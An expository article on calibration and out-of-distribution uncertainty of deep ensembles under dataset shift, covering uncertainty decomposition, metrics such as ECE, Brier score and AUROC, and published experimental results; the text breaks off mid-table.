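# Calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty of deep ensembles under dataset shift

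## What a deep ensemble is and how data can shift

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, trained for the same task on the same training set but from different random initial weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and it is usually more accurate than a typical member's. Disagreement among members also indicates that the prediction may be unreliable, since members that give very different answers to the same input cannot all be right. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks. They add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual members are calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match how often they are right.

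A single image classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of the top class is the network's confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how this confidence can mislead. The data constrain the fitted function near the training points, but farther away the function extrapolates, and the softmax converts a large score into a probability close to 1. The network can therefore assign a point far from all the training data to a class with confidence close to 1, even though other functions that fit the same data would classify it differently. Training several networks as an ensemble provides a handful of these other functions.

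### Training the members and averaging them

The usual recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The user trains M networks independently, each with its own random initial weights and its own random ordering of the examples. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. The cross-entropy loss used by most classifiers qualifies. The original recipe also included adversarial training as an optional step, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes that raise the loss. This step helped on only some datasets. Later definitions, such as the one in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), mention only the random seed.

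For classification, the ensemble averages probabilities. If pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k for some input, the ensemble's probability is

P(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k).

Three members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 thus yield 0.6. For regression, where the answer is a number, each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble reports

μ = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ and σ² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)².

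The ensemble's variance σ² is the average of the variances its members predict plus the variance of their means. If two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble has a mean of 12 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members as a default. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first five. Five members need five times the computation and storage of one, and ten need ten times, though members can train in parallel.

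Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different random sample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results than when they trained every member on the full set. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. But when members differ only in their random seed, the variation among them measures how much predictions depend on the randomness of training, not how much they would change with a different training set. Jain and Bates estimated both effects by retraining networks on randomly reweighted versions of the data, and in their experiments the randomness of training had the larger effect. This supports using seed-only ensembles on ordinary test data, but leaves open what happens when the shared training set leads every member to make the same mistake.

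### Shifted inputs and unknown classes

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift and distinguished two situations.

In one kind of shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label is still among the classes the model learned. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Snoek and Nado, 2020) gives the example of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their accuracy is very different at hospitals that did not supply their training images, partly because hospitals take and process the images in slightly different ways. X-rays from these hospitals are shifted inputs, but the possible labels are still pneumonia and no pneumonia.

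In the other situation, the true class is not among the model's classes. Snoek and Nado give the example of a cat-versus-dog classifier shown a photograph of an airplane. The softmax has to divide all the probability between cat and dog, so the best possible output is near 50/50. In detection tasks, this kind of input is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

The difference determines what an evaluator can measure. For the X-rays, the evaluator can collect correct labels and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. For the airplane, every possible answer is wrong, so the evaluator can only check whether the model's uncertainty is higher than on cats and dogs. A user would also want a more cautious diagnosis for the X-ray, but no answer at all for the airplane. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues,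 2022) uses "OOD" for test sets whose images all belong to known classes, so it helps to check which data the label refers to before comparing two results.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. A calibrated model gets about 80 of them right. A model that gets only 65 right is overconfident, and one that gets 92 right is underconfident.

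Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, and it depends on the distribution of inputs. A model that is perfectly calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at the next. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. If half of all pictures show cats, a model that assigns every picture a 50% chance of showing a cat is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish pictures with cats from those without. Evaluators therefore use several measures, including the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

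Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their time were mostly overconfident. Their partial explanation is that after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by pushing the predicted probabilities closer to 1. Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer architectures are often better calibrated from the start.

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. It divides every logit z(k) by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

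q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T).

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A T above 1 flattens them, bringing them closer to equal across all classes as T grows, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 99% drops to about 91%. The user picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out validation data, which makes the correct labels there as probable as possible. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the top prediction and the accuracy stay the same. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on a 100-class image dataset fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

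The method assumes that later inputs resemble the validation data. It also applies the same T to every input, so it cannot lower confidence on the airplane without also lowering it on the cats.

Two other alternatives to deep ensembles also average several predictions, but take them from a single training run. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout, proposed by Gal and Ghahramani, leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network several times and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani derive this as approximate Bayesian inference, though *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) cites later work that disputes the derivation and finds the estimates very sensitive to the dropout settings. Variational inference, as in the algorithm in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), replaces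 each weight's single value with a probability distribution and averages predictions over weights drawn from these distributions. Gillis and Trappenberg see a weakness in both methods because the sampled networks tend to be variations on one solution, whereas networks trained from separate random starts arrive at different ones.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can come about in more than one way, and the members' separate outputs show which. The standard tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

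H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, 1 bit for a 50/50 choice between two classes, and log₂ K bits for K equally likely classes.

The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its averaged prediction, H(P). To split it, first write the P(k) in front of the logarithm as the average of the members' probabilities:

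H(P) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ P(k).

Then replace log₂ P(k) with log₂ pₘ(k) − log₂ (pₘ(k)/P(k)), which is the same quantity. The sum falls into two parts:

H(P) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ (pₘ(k)/P(k)).

The first part is the average uncertainty of the members. The second is their disagreement, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member and the ensemble. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so disagreement is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Abe and colleagues call this disagreement the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Jain and Bates call the same expression mutual information. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up the divergences without dividing by the number of members, M, so their figure is M times larger. Disagreement among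 M members cannot exceed log₂ M bits, or about 2.3 bits for five members, however many classes there are.

The same can be done with a simpler quantity, 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two random draws from the distribution give different classes. For each class, the average of the members' squared probabilities equals the square of their average plus their variance. It follows that

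1 − Σₖ P(k)² = (1/M) Σₘ (1 − Σₖ pₘ(k)²) + Σₖ Varₘ(pₘ(k)),

which again is average member uncertainty plus disagreement, this time with variance in the second place. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that every proper scoring rule brings its own split. The logarithmic score leads to entropy and the Brier score, a squared error, to the quadratic version. They themselves prefer to compare predictions with one another in pairs instead of with the average, and for the quadratic measure this doubles the disagreement. Two papers can thus report different numbers for identical predictions.

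Researchers often call the members' average uncertainty aleatoric, meaning noise in the data, and the members' disagreement epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge about the right model. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that these labels are a modelling convention. Three examples of two-class ensembles show why the labels need caution.

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Average member (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Quadratic total | Quadratic average member | Variance |
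|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| All 99/1, on an input unlike any in training | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

When all members give 50/50, the full one bit of uncertainty comes from their individual predictions and none from disagreement between them. The picture may be too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, or the members may all have learned too little to classify it. The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases.

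When half the members predict 99/1 and the other half predict 1/99, the average is again 50/50, and a user who sees only the average cannot tell this ensemble from one whose members are all undecided. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases. Here, each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between members.

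The unanimous ensemble is the dangerous one because its members all predict 99/1 for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. Total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and disagreement is zero, just as for an easy, familiar picture. Disagreement is usually labelled epistemic uncertainty, so by that label the ensemble has none, even though its members have no basis for their answer. Any other measure that depends only on the members' probabilities would also be the same for both pictures, and adding more members that predict 99/1 would not change this.

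### Two hopes

One hope for ensembles on changing data is that their confidence falls as their accuracy falls. If blur cuts a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70%, its average confidence should also drop to about 70%. Ovadia and colleagues describe this as the ideal because people who rely on the predictions could then allow for the model's growing uncertainty.

The other hope is that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. The reasoning is that shared training data force the members to give similar answers, but constrain them less on inputs far from the data. Either hope can come true without the other. For example, if all members drift towards 50/50 together, confidence falls but disagreement stays at zero.

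Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found early evidence that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, which belonged to none of the training classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters grew as they added members, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout. The members disagreed more on letters that looked least like digits and agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Abe and colleagues later tested this idea on shifted images from known classes. Disagreement rose under shift, but among inputs on which the members were equally uncertain on average, it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. This suggests that the rise mostly follows from the uncertainty of the individual networks.

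## Choosing measures of uncertainty for shifted data

An evaluator with correct labels for some shifted inputs can check whether an ensemble's probabilities are right on average, and whether most of its mistakes are low-confidence predictions. An ensemble can have one property without the other.

Calibration matters most to people who act on the probabilities themselves. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for going without it on a wet day, carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. When the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based on that forecast alone does better. If it is miscalibrated, a different threshold may be better, but finding it takes records of past forecasts and weather, which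 may no longer apply after a shift.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. If bin j holds nⱼ predictions with average confidence confⱼ, and a share accⱼ of them are correct, then

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) |accⱼ − confⱼ|.

A reliability diagram plots accⱼ against confⱼ, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error, so Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, also report a version without it:

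signed ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) (accⱼ − confⱼ).

The sum simplifies to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so it doesn't depend on the bins. A negative value means the model is overconfident overall. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in signed ECE. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of input but assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half the inputs and 0.7 to the other half. Its signed ECE is zero and its ECE is 0.10. Seligmann and colleagues found that such cancellation is rare in practice, because most models are overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all. For example, a single network had an ECE of 0.0463 and a signed ECE of −0.0457 on a shifted set of wildlife photographs.

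Both versions cover only the top prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes this top-label calibration from class-wise calibration, which covers the probabilities of each class separately, and from full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all classes together. The difference matters when an unlikely class has severe consequences. For example, a low top-label ECE is no evidence that tumours are present in 5% of the cases where the model gives a tumour a 5% probability.

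### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins. Let pᵢ(k) be the probability that the model gives to class k for input i, and let yᵢ(k) be 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. In its summed form, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − yᵢ(k))²,

which runs from 0 to 2. Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, so on ImageNet their figures are 1,000 times smaller. If tᵢ is the correct class of input i, then

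NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(tᵢ).

Both are proper scoring rules, which reward reporting the true probabilities. For an event with true probability q and a forecast p, the expected Brier score is

2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The plain absolute error isn't proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and if q is 0.6, a forecaster minimises this by claiming certainty.

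NLL penalizes very small probabilities for the correct class much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, its NLL on that input doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while its Brier score barely changes. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the NLL of a shifted test set. This makes NLL useful when such mistakes are the main danger, but less reliable when a few of the labels are wrong.

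A low score can come from good calibration or from high accuracy, and the Brier score splits into parts that show which. Group the inputs that receive identical predictions. In group j, let pⱼ(k) be the predicted probability of class k and fⱼ(k) the share of inputs that belong to it, and let f(k) be its share in the whole dataset. Then Brier = reliability − resolution + label uncertainty, where

reliability = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) Σₖ (pⱼ(k) − fⱼ(k))²,

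resolution = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) Σₖ (fⱼ(k) − f(k))²,

label uncertainty = Σₖ f(k)(1 − f(k)).

In the Brier score, reliability is the calibration error, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the predictions separate inputs with different outcomes, and higher is better. Label uncertainty depends only on the data. Only the reliability term measures calibration, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that the full score does not purely capture it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the Brier score as a measure of total calibration, in contrast to the top-label ECE.

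### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models classify the same shifted inputs into many classes, and each is right 60% of the time. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9, and model B gives every one 0.6. Model C gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 85% of them. It gives the other half 0.65 and is right on 35%. The Brier score and NLL below treat each confidence as a forecast of whether the top prediction is correct.

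| Model | ECE | Signed ECE | Brier | NLL | Accuracy on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 60% |
| C | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.455 | 0.66 | 85% |

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is the same for every input, so it cannot help anyone decide when to abstain. Model C is overconfident throughout, yet the more confident half of its predictions is 85% accurate. The Brier score slightly favours C. Label uncertainty contributes 0.48 to each model's score. Poor reliability adds 0.18 for A and 0.10 for C, while resolution subtracts 0.125 for C, giving totals of 0.66 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.455 for C.

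If labels from the shifted data became available, recalibration could remove the reliability term. A would improve to 0.48, no better than B, and C would improve to 0.355. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the more general fact that, for any proper scoring rule, the calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the score.

B's perfect ECE is also partly luck. On familiar data where the models are right 90% of the time, A would be perfectly calibrated and B underconfident by 0.30. Constant confidence can match accuracy at only one level of shift, so an evaluator should measure ECE at several levels.

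Constant predictors also beat trained networks on ECE in real comparisons. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a model that always gives each class a probability of 10%. The constant model had 10% accuracy and an ECE of zero, while the best network had 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines recalibration across domains for language models used as judges, uses the Brier score and NLL as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

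### Deciding when to abstain

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and passes other inputs on, for example to a human expert. An accuracy-against-confidence curve shows, for each threshold, the accuracy of the predictions at or above it. At a threshold of 0.7, model A keeps all its predictions, which are 60% accurate, B keeps none, and C keeps half, which are 85% accurate. Neither A nor B can rank its predictions, but their curves differ because the curve also depends on calibration.

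*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends accuracy-rejection curves. The evaluator removes the least confident 10% of each model's predictions, then 20% and so on, and compares the models' accuracy on the remaining predictions at each step. A and B now have the same curve, flat at 60% accuracy, while C's accuracy rises to 85% when half its predictions are removed.

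An operator has to choose the threshold before the data shift, so these curves don't fully show how a system behaves in use. A threshold that rejects 10% of X-rays at the original hospital may reject 2% or 40% at another. Reporting the accuracy and the share of inputs answered at a threshold fixed on familiar data is useful for this reason.

Another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Applied to mistakes, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and B and 0.76 for C. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing AUROC between models that make different mistakes, because each model's mistakes define a different detection problem. For example, a network might make 20 errors on 100 inputs, where ten are its ten least confident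 predictions and the other ten are spread evenly through the rest. An ensemble that keeps the same order of confidence but corrects the first ten errors raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and does at least as well at every rejection rate. But its AUROC is lower, at 0.44 instead of 0.75, because only the errors that are hard to detect from confidence remain.

### Detecting unknown classes

This objection does not apply to detecting OOD inputs, where every model has to separate the same two sets. Here the AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. The score can be entropy, disagreement or 1 minus the confidence.

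The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones, whereas the false-positive rate at 95% recall uses a single threshold. If OOD inputs are the positive class, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of them, then reports the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. Many papers instead treat familiar inputs as positive and report the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The two figures generally differ, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

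Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs with a false-positive rate of 5%, only about 2% of its alarms are real. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) advises computing precision, here the share of alarms that are real, at the prevalence expected in the target population. It also notes that ranking measures such as the AUROC cannot replace a check of calibration. Halving every uncertainty score, for instance, leaves the AUROC unchanged.

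### Interval coverage for regression

For regression, the evaluator can check how often the true value lies inside the prediction intervals. An ensemble prediction with a mean of 12 and a variance of 5, treated as a normal distribution, has a 90% interval from about 8.3 to 15.7. Such intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. If they contain it only 70% of the time on shifted data, the ensemble is overconfident on that data.

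Seligmann and colleagues average the gap between nominal and actual coverage over ten levels. They report it with and without the sign, and a positive signed value means that the intervals are too wide. Coverage alone can mislead in the same way as ECE, since a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall spread of outcomes can have perfect coverage. On a small housing dataset without shift, their deep ensemble had a larger coverage error than a single network, 0.099 against 0.036, because its intervals were too wide. Coverage alone would therefore favor the single network, even though the ensemble had a much lower squared error and a better likelihood.

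### Bins and small samples

The binned ECE tends to be too high, especially on small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 200 predictions with confidences around 0.8, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 20, the accuracy in each bin will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.07 even though the model has no calibration error. With 2,000 predictions per bin, it would be about 0.007. Labels for shifted data are often scarce, so a model can look worse calibrated under shift simply because the shifted test set is smaller. Computing ECE for the unshifted data on random subsets the same size as the shifted set makes the comparison fairer.

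Lane describes ways to judge how much of a result is due to chance. In bootstrapping, the evaluator recomputes the measure on many datasets drawn with replacement from the original. In a related method, the evaluator draws new labels from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve represents perfect calibration, the resulting ECEs show how large the ECE would be from chance alone.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that most networks are confident on most inputs, so equal-width bins at low confidence are nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this. Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that gives both a 50% probability of label 1 has an ECE of zero. If these probabilities change to 49.9% and 50.1%,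 the ECE without bins jumps to 0.499. An odd number of equal-width bins puts both predictions in the middle bin, so the ECE is zero, but an even number puts them in separate bins, so it is 0.499 again. Gopalan and Hu discuss an alternative, smooth calibration error, which changes only gradually when predictions do but does not extend easily beyond two classes.

Berta and colleagues avoid binning by fitting a recalibration function on part of the labelled data and measuring how much it improves the score on the rest. No fitted function can beat the best possible one, so their estimate of calibration error is, if anything, too low on average, whereas the binned ECE is usually too high. Their method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, so the two don't cancel out. It still needs labels from the shifted distribution.

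### Comparing ensembles fairly

Ensembling methods differ in how sharp their averaged probabilities are, and tuning a single temperature for each method can often correct this. Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should compare log-likelihoods only after this tuning. On ImageNet, they gave each ensemble member a different random crop of the test image. The crops seemed to worsen the ensemble's log-likelihood before tuning, but improved it once each version was at its best temperature.

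To avoid tuning and scoring on the same images, the evaluation splits the test set in half, fits the temperature on one half and scores the other, then swaps the halves. It repeats this with five random splits and averages the results.

That study covers only familiar data. Under shift, the score also depends on the data used to tune the temperature. Tuning on familiar validation data gives the score a user without shifted labels would get. Tuning on shifted labels shows how much of the loss a single temperature could have removed, though few users can achieve that reduction. A fair report includes both scores, along with the untuned score if users will run the ensemble as it is.

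Even after tuning, the log-likelihood mixes calibration with accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between accuracy and the tuned log-likelihood. An ensemble that is more accurate than a single network will usually have a lower NLL even if its confidence is no more trustworthy, so accuracy and the reliability term should be reported with NLL.

### Comparing scores across datasets

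A score can also change between datasets while the model's behaviour stays the same. If 50% of patients have a disease at one hospital and 10% have it at another, the label uncertainty in the Brier score is 0.50 at the first and 0.18 at the second. The model's score may look better at the second hospital only because the cases there are easier to guess. Comparing two models on the same dataset avoids this problem because label uncertainty is the same for both.

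ECE depends on how often each prediction occurs. In an example from Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, the true probability of an event is always 0.5, but a model predicts 0.3 for one kind of input and 0.6 for another. If the first kind makes up 10% of the data, the ECE is 0.11. If it makes up 90%, the ECE is 0.19, although each prediction is exactly as wrong as before. They propose a kernel-based measure that responds less to such changes. It stayed stable when they made ImageNet photographs darker or brighter, which they take as a sign of robustness. However, they assume that the accuracy behind each prediction stays the same when brightness changes. This can fail because inputs that receive the same confidence can differ in difficulty, and a shift can bring in more of the hard ones. The ordinary ECE is more relevant to a user who wants to know the average error on the new data.

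### Averages that hide the worst case

Averaging ECE over types of image corruption can hide poor calibration on one of them. An ensemble with an ECE of 0.04 on 15 types and 0.40 on a sixteenth has an average of only 0.0625. Ovadia and colleagues show the quartiles and extremes across 16 types of corruption at each intensity, so such a failure remains visible.

Pooling all the images before computing ECE can hide miscalibration further. If every prediction has a confidence of 0.8, and 90% are right in fog and 70% are right in snow, the ECE is 0.10 in each condition. With equal numbers of both, the pooled ECE is zero. Pooling can also hide miscalibration on particular groups of people. For a network that classifies online comments, Seligmann and colleagues found an ECE of 0.316 on the group of comments where its accuracy was lowest. Evaluations should also include familiar data, since Roschewitz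 and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

### Matching measure to purpose

| Purpose | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the probabilities | Brier score or NLL | Accuracy and a reliability diagram |
| Finding overconfidence | Signed ECE | ECE, its bins and the sample size |
| Comparing ensembling methods | NLL at each method's tuned temperature | Untuned NLL, accuracy and the tuning data |
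| Deciding when to abstain | Accuracy-rejection curve | Accuracy and share answered at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Detecting unknown classes | AUROC and false-positive rate at 95% recall | Precision at the expected rate of unknown inputs |
| Giving intervals in regression | Interval coverage | Interval width and NLL |
| Guarding against the worst shift | Worst result by corruption or group | The spread of results and the familiar-data score |

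## What to expect from an ensemble as data shift

Ovadia and colleagues made the best-known measurements of ensembles under shift. They trained networks from scratch on photographs, text, advertising records and bacterial DNA, and compared ensembles of ten members with single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. They tuned every method only on data from the training distribution, so none could be tuned to the shifts in advance.

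### Corrupted photographs

The photograph experiments used 20-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet. The networks were tested on 80 altered copies of each test set, covering 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over these copies. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 copies, for example, the ensemble's ECE was above 0.110.

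| Dataset and percentile | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet, 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

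At the 25th percentile across corrupted copies of CIFAR-10, a single network with temperature scaling was better calibrated than the ensemble. The ensemble was better calibrated on the harder copies. Between the median and the 75th percentile, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.073, compared with 0.131 for the temperature-scaled network. A temperature fitted to clean images corrects only the overconfidence the network shows on those images, and corruption makes it more overconfident.

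Dropout was about as well calibrated as the ensemble up to the median, but its predictions were worse overall. The median Brier score on CIFAR-10, summed over classes rather than averaged, was 0.425 for a single network, 0.349 for dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the single network's median ECE but a slightly worse Brier score (0.754 against 0.733), while the ensemble scored 0.667. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the best calibration on the harder copies. Single networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble.

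### Digits and advertisements

Ensembles did not perform best in every test. Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from MNIST or moved them sideways. Variational inference was the least accurate method on the original digits but had the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones, because its predictions were less confident and it made fewer high-confidence errors. But on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its median Brier score was 0.363, worse than dropout and the ensemble, and it was hard to get working at all on ImageNet or with text networks. Seven years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still list weaker performance than ensembles under shift among the drawbacks of variational inference. MNIST is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for harder data.

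The advertising task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To simulate a shift, the experimenters replaced each categorical value with a random one at a set probability. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most of the probabilities tested, but dropout did better above 60%. Temperature scaling worsened the single network's Brier score.

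The ensemble's median ECE on the altered ad data was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097 and worse than dropout's 0.085. But the ensemble beat the other methods over most of the range on the Brier score's reliability term, which also measures calibration. The two measures can rank methods differently because reliability squares each gap between prediction and outcome, which gives large gaps more weight.

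About 25% of the ads received a click, so predicting a 25% chance of a click for every ad gives a Brier score of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble scored 0.395 and dropout scored 0.393, so on that data a user would have done better by predicting 25% for every ad than by using either model.

### Text and bacteria

The text network learned to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups. Ovadia and colleagues then showed it messages from ten other newsgroups, which they call shifted, and sentences from an unrelated collection. Neither set belongs to a class the network had learned, so both are OOD and every answer to them counts as a mistake. On mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar text, the ensemble's confident answers were right more often than those of any other method. Most methods were more uncertain about the shifted messages than about the familiar ones, but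 the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the shifted messages than the other methods did. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on them.

The DNA network had to assign sequences to ten classes of bacteria, and the test added sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct. That figure would be higher in a laboratory that encounters fewer unknown bacteria. The ranking of methods is more likely to carry over to other settings than the figure is.

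### How many members

Ovadia and colleagues also tried ensembles of up to 50 members on increasingly blurred images. Larger ensembles had better Brier scores, but most of the improvement came from the first five members. This follows from how averaging works. Members that differ only in their random seed are independent draws from the same training procedure. Let V be the variance of their probabilities for an input, summed over the classes. Averaged over random seeds, the Brier score of M members is then

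Brier(M) = Brier(∞) + V/M,

where Brier(∞) is the score of an unlimited number of members. Moving from one member to M improves the score by V(1 − 1/M). Five members therefore deliver 80% of the possible improvement, ten deliver 90% and fifty deliver 98%, however strong the shift is.

A stronger shift usually raises V, which makes an ensemble more worthwhile, but it also raises Brier(∞), which no number of members can reduce. The CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of the sizes. Ten members improved the median score from 0.425 to 0.299. If that was 90% of the possible improvement, five members would have reached about 0.313 and an unlimited number about 0.285. (The formula holds for averages, so applying it to medians is only an approximation.)

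Estimating how much an ensemble's members disagree takes more members than improving their average prediction. The usual formula divides the squared deviations by M, which makes the variance on average 20% too low with five members and 10% too low with ten. The estimate for any single input is also noisy. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from five members is about 70% of the true variance. Five members are enough for someone who needs only better probabilities, but rejecting individual inputs based on their variance is a reason to train more.

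### More graceful, but far from calibrated

Quartiles over all corruption strengths give little information about the worst conditions. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested 18-layer networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images with the strongest corruption.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, strongest corruption | ECE, strongest corruption |
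|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
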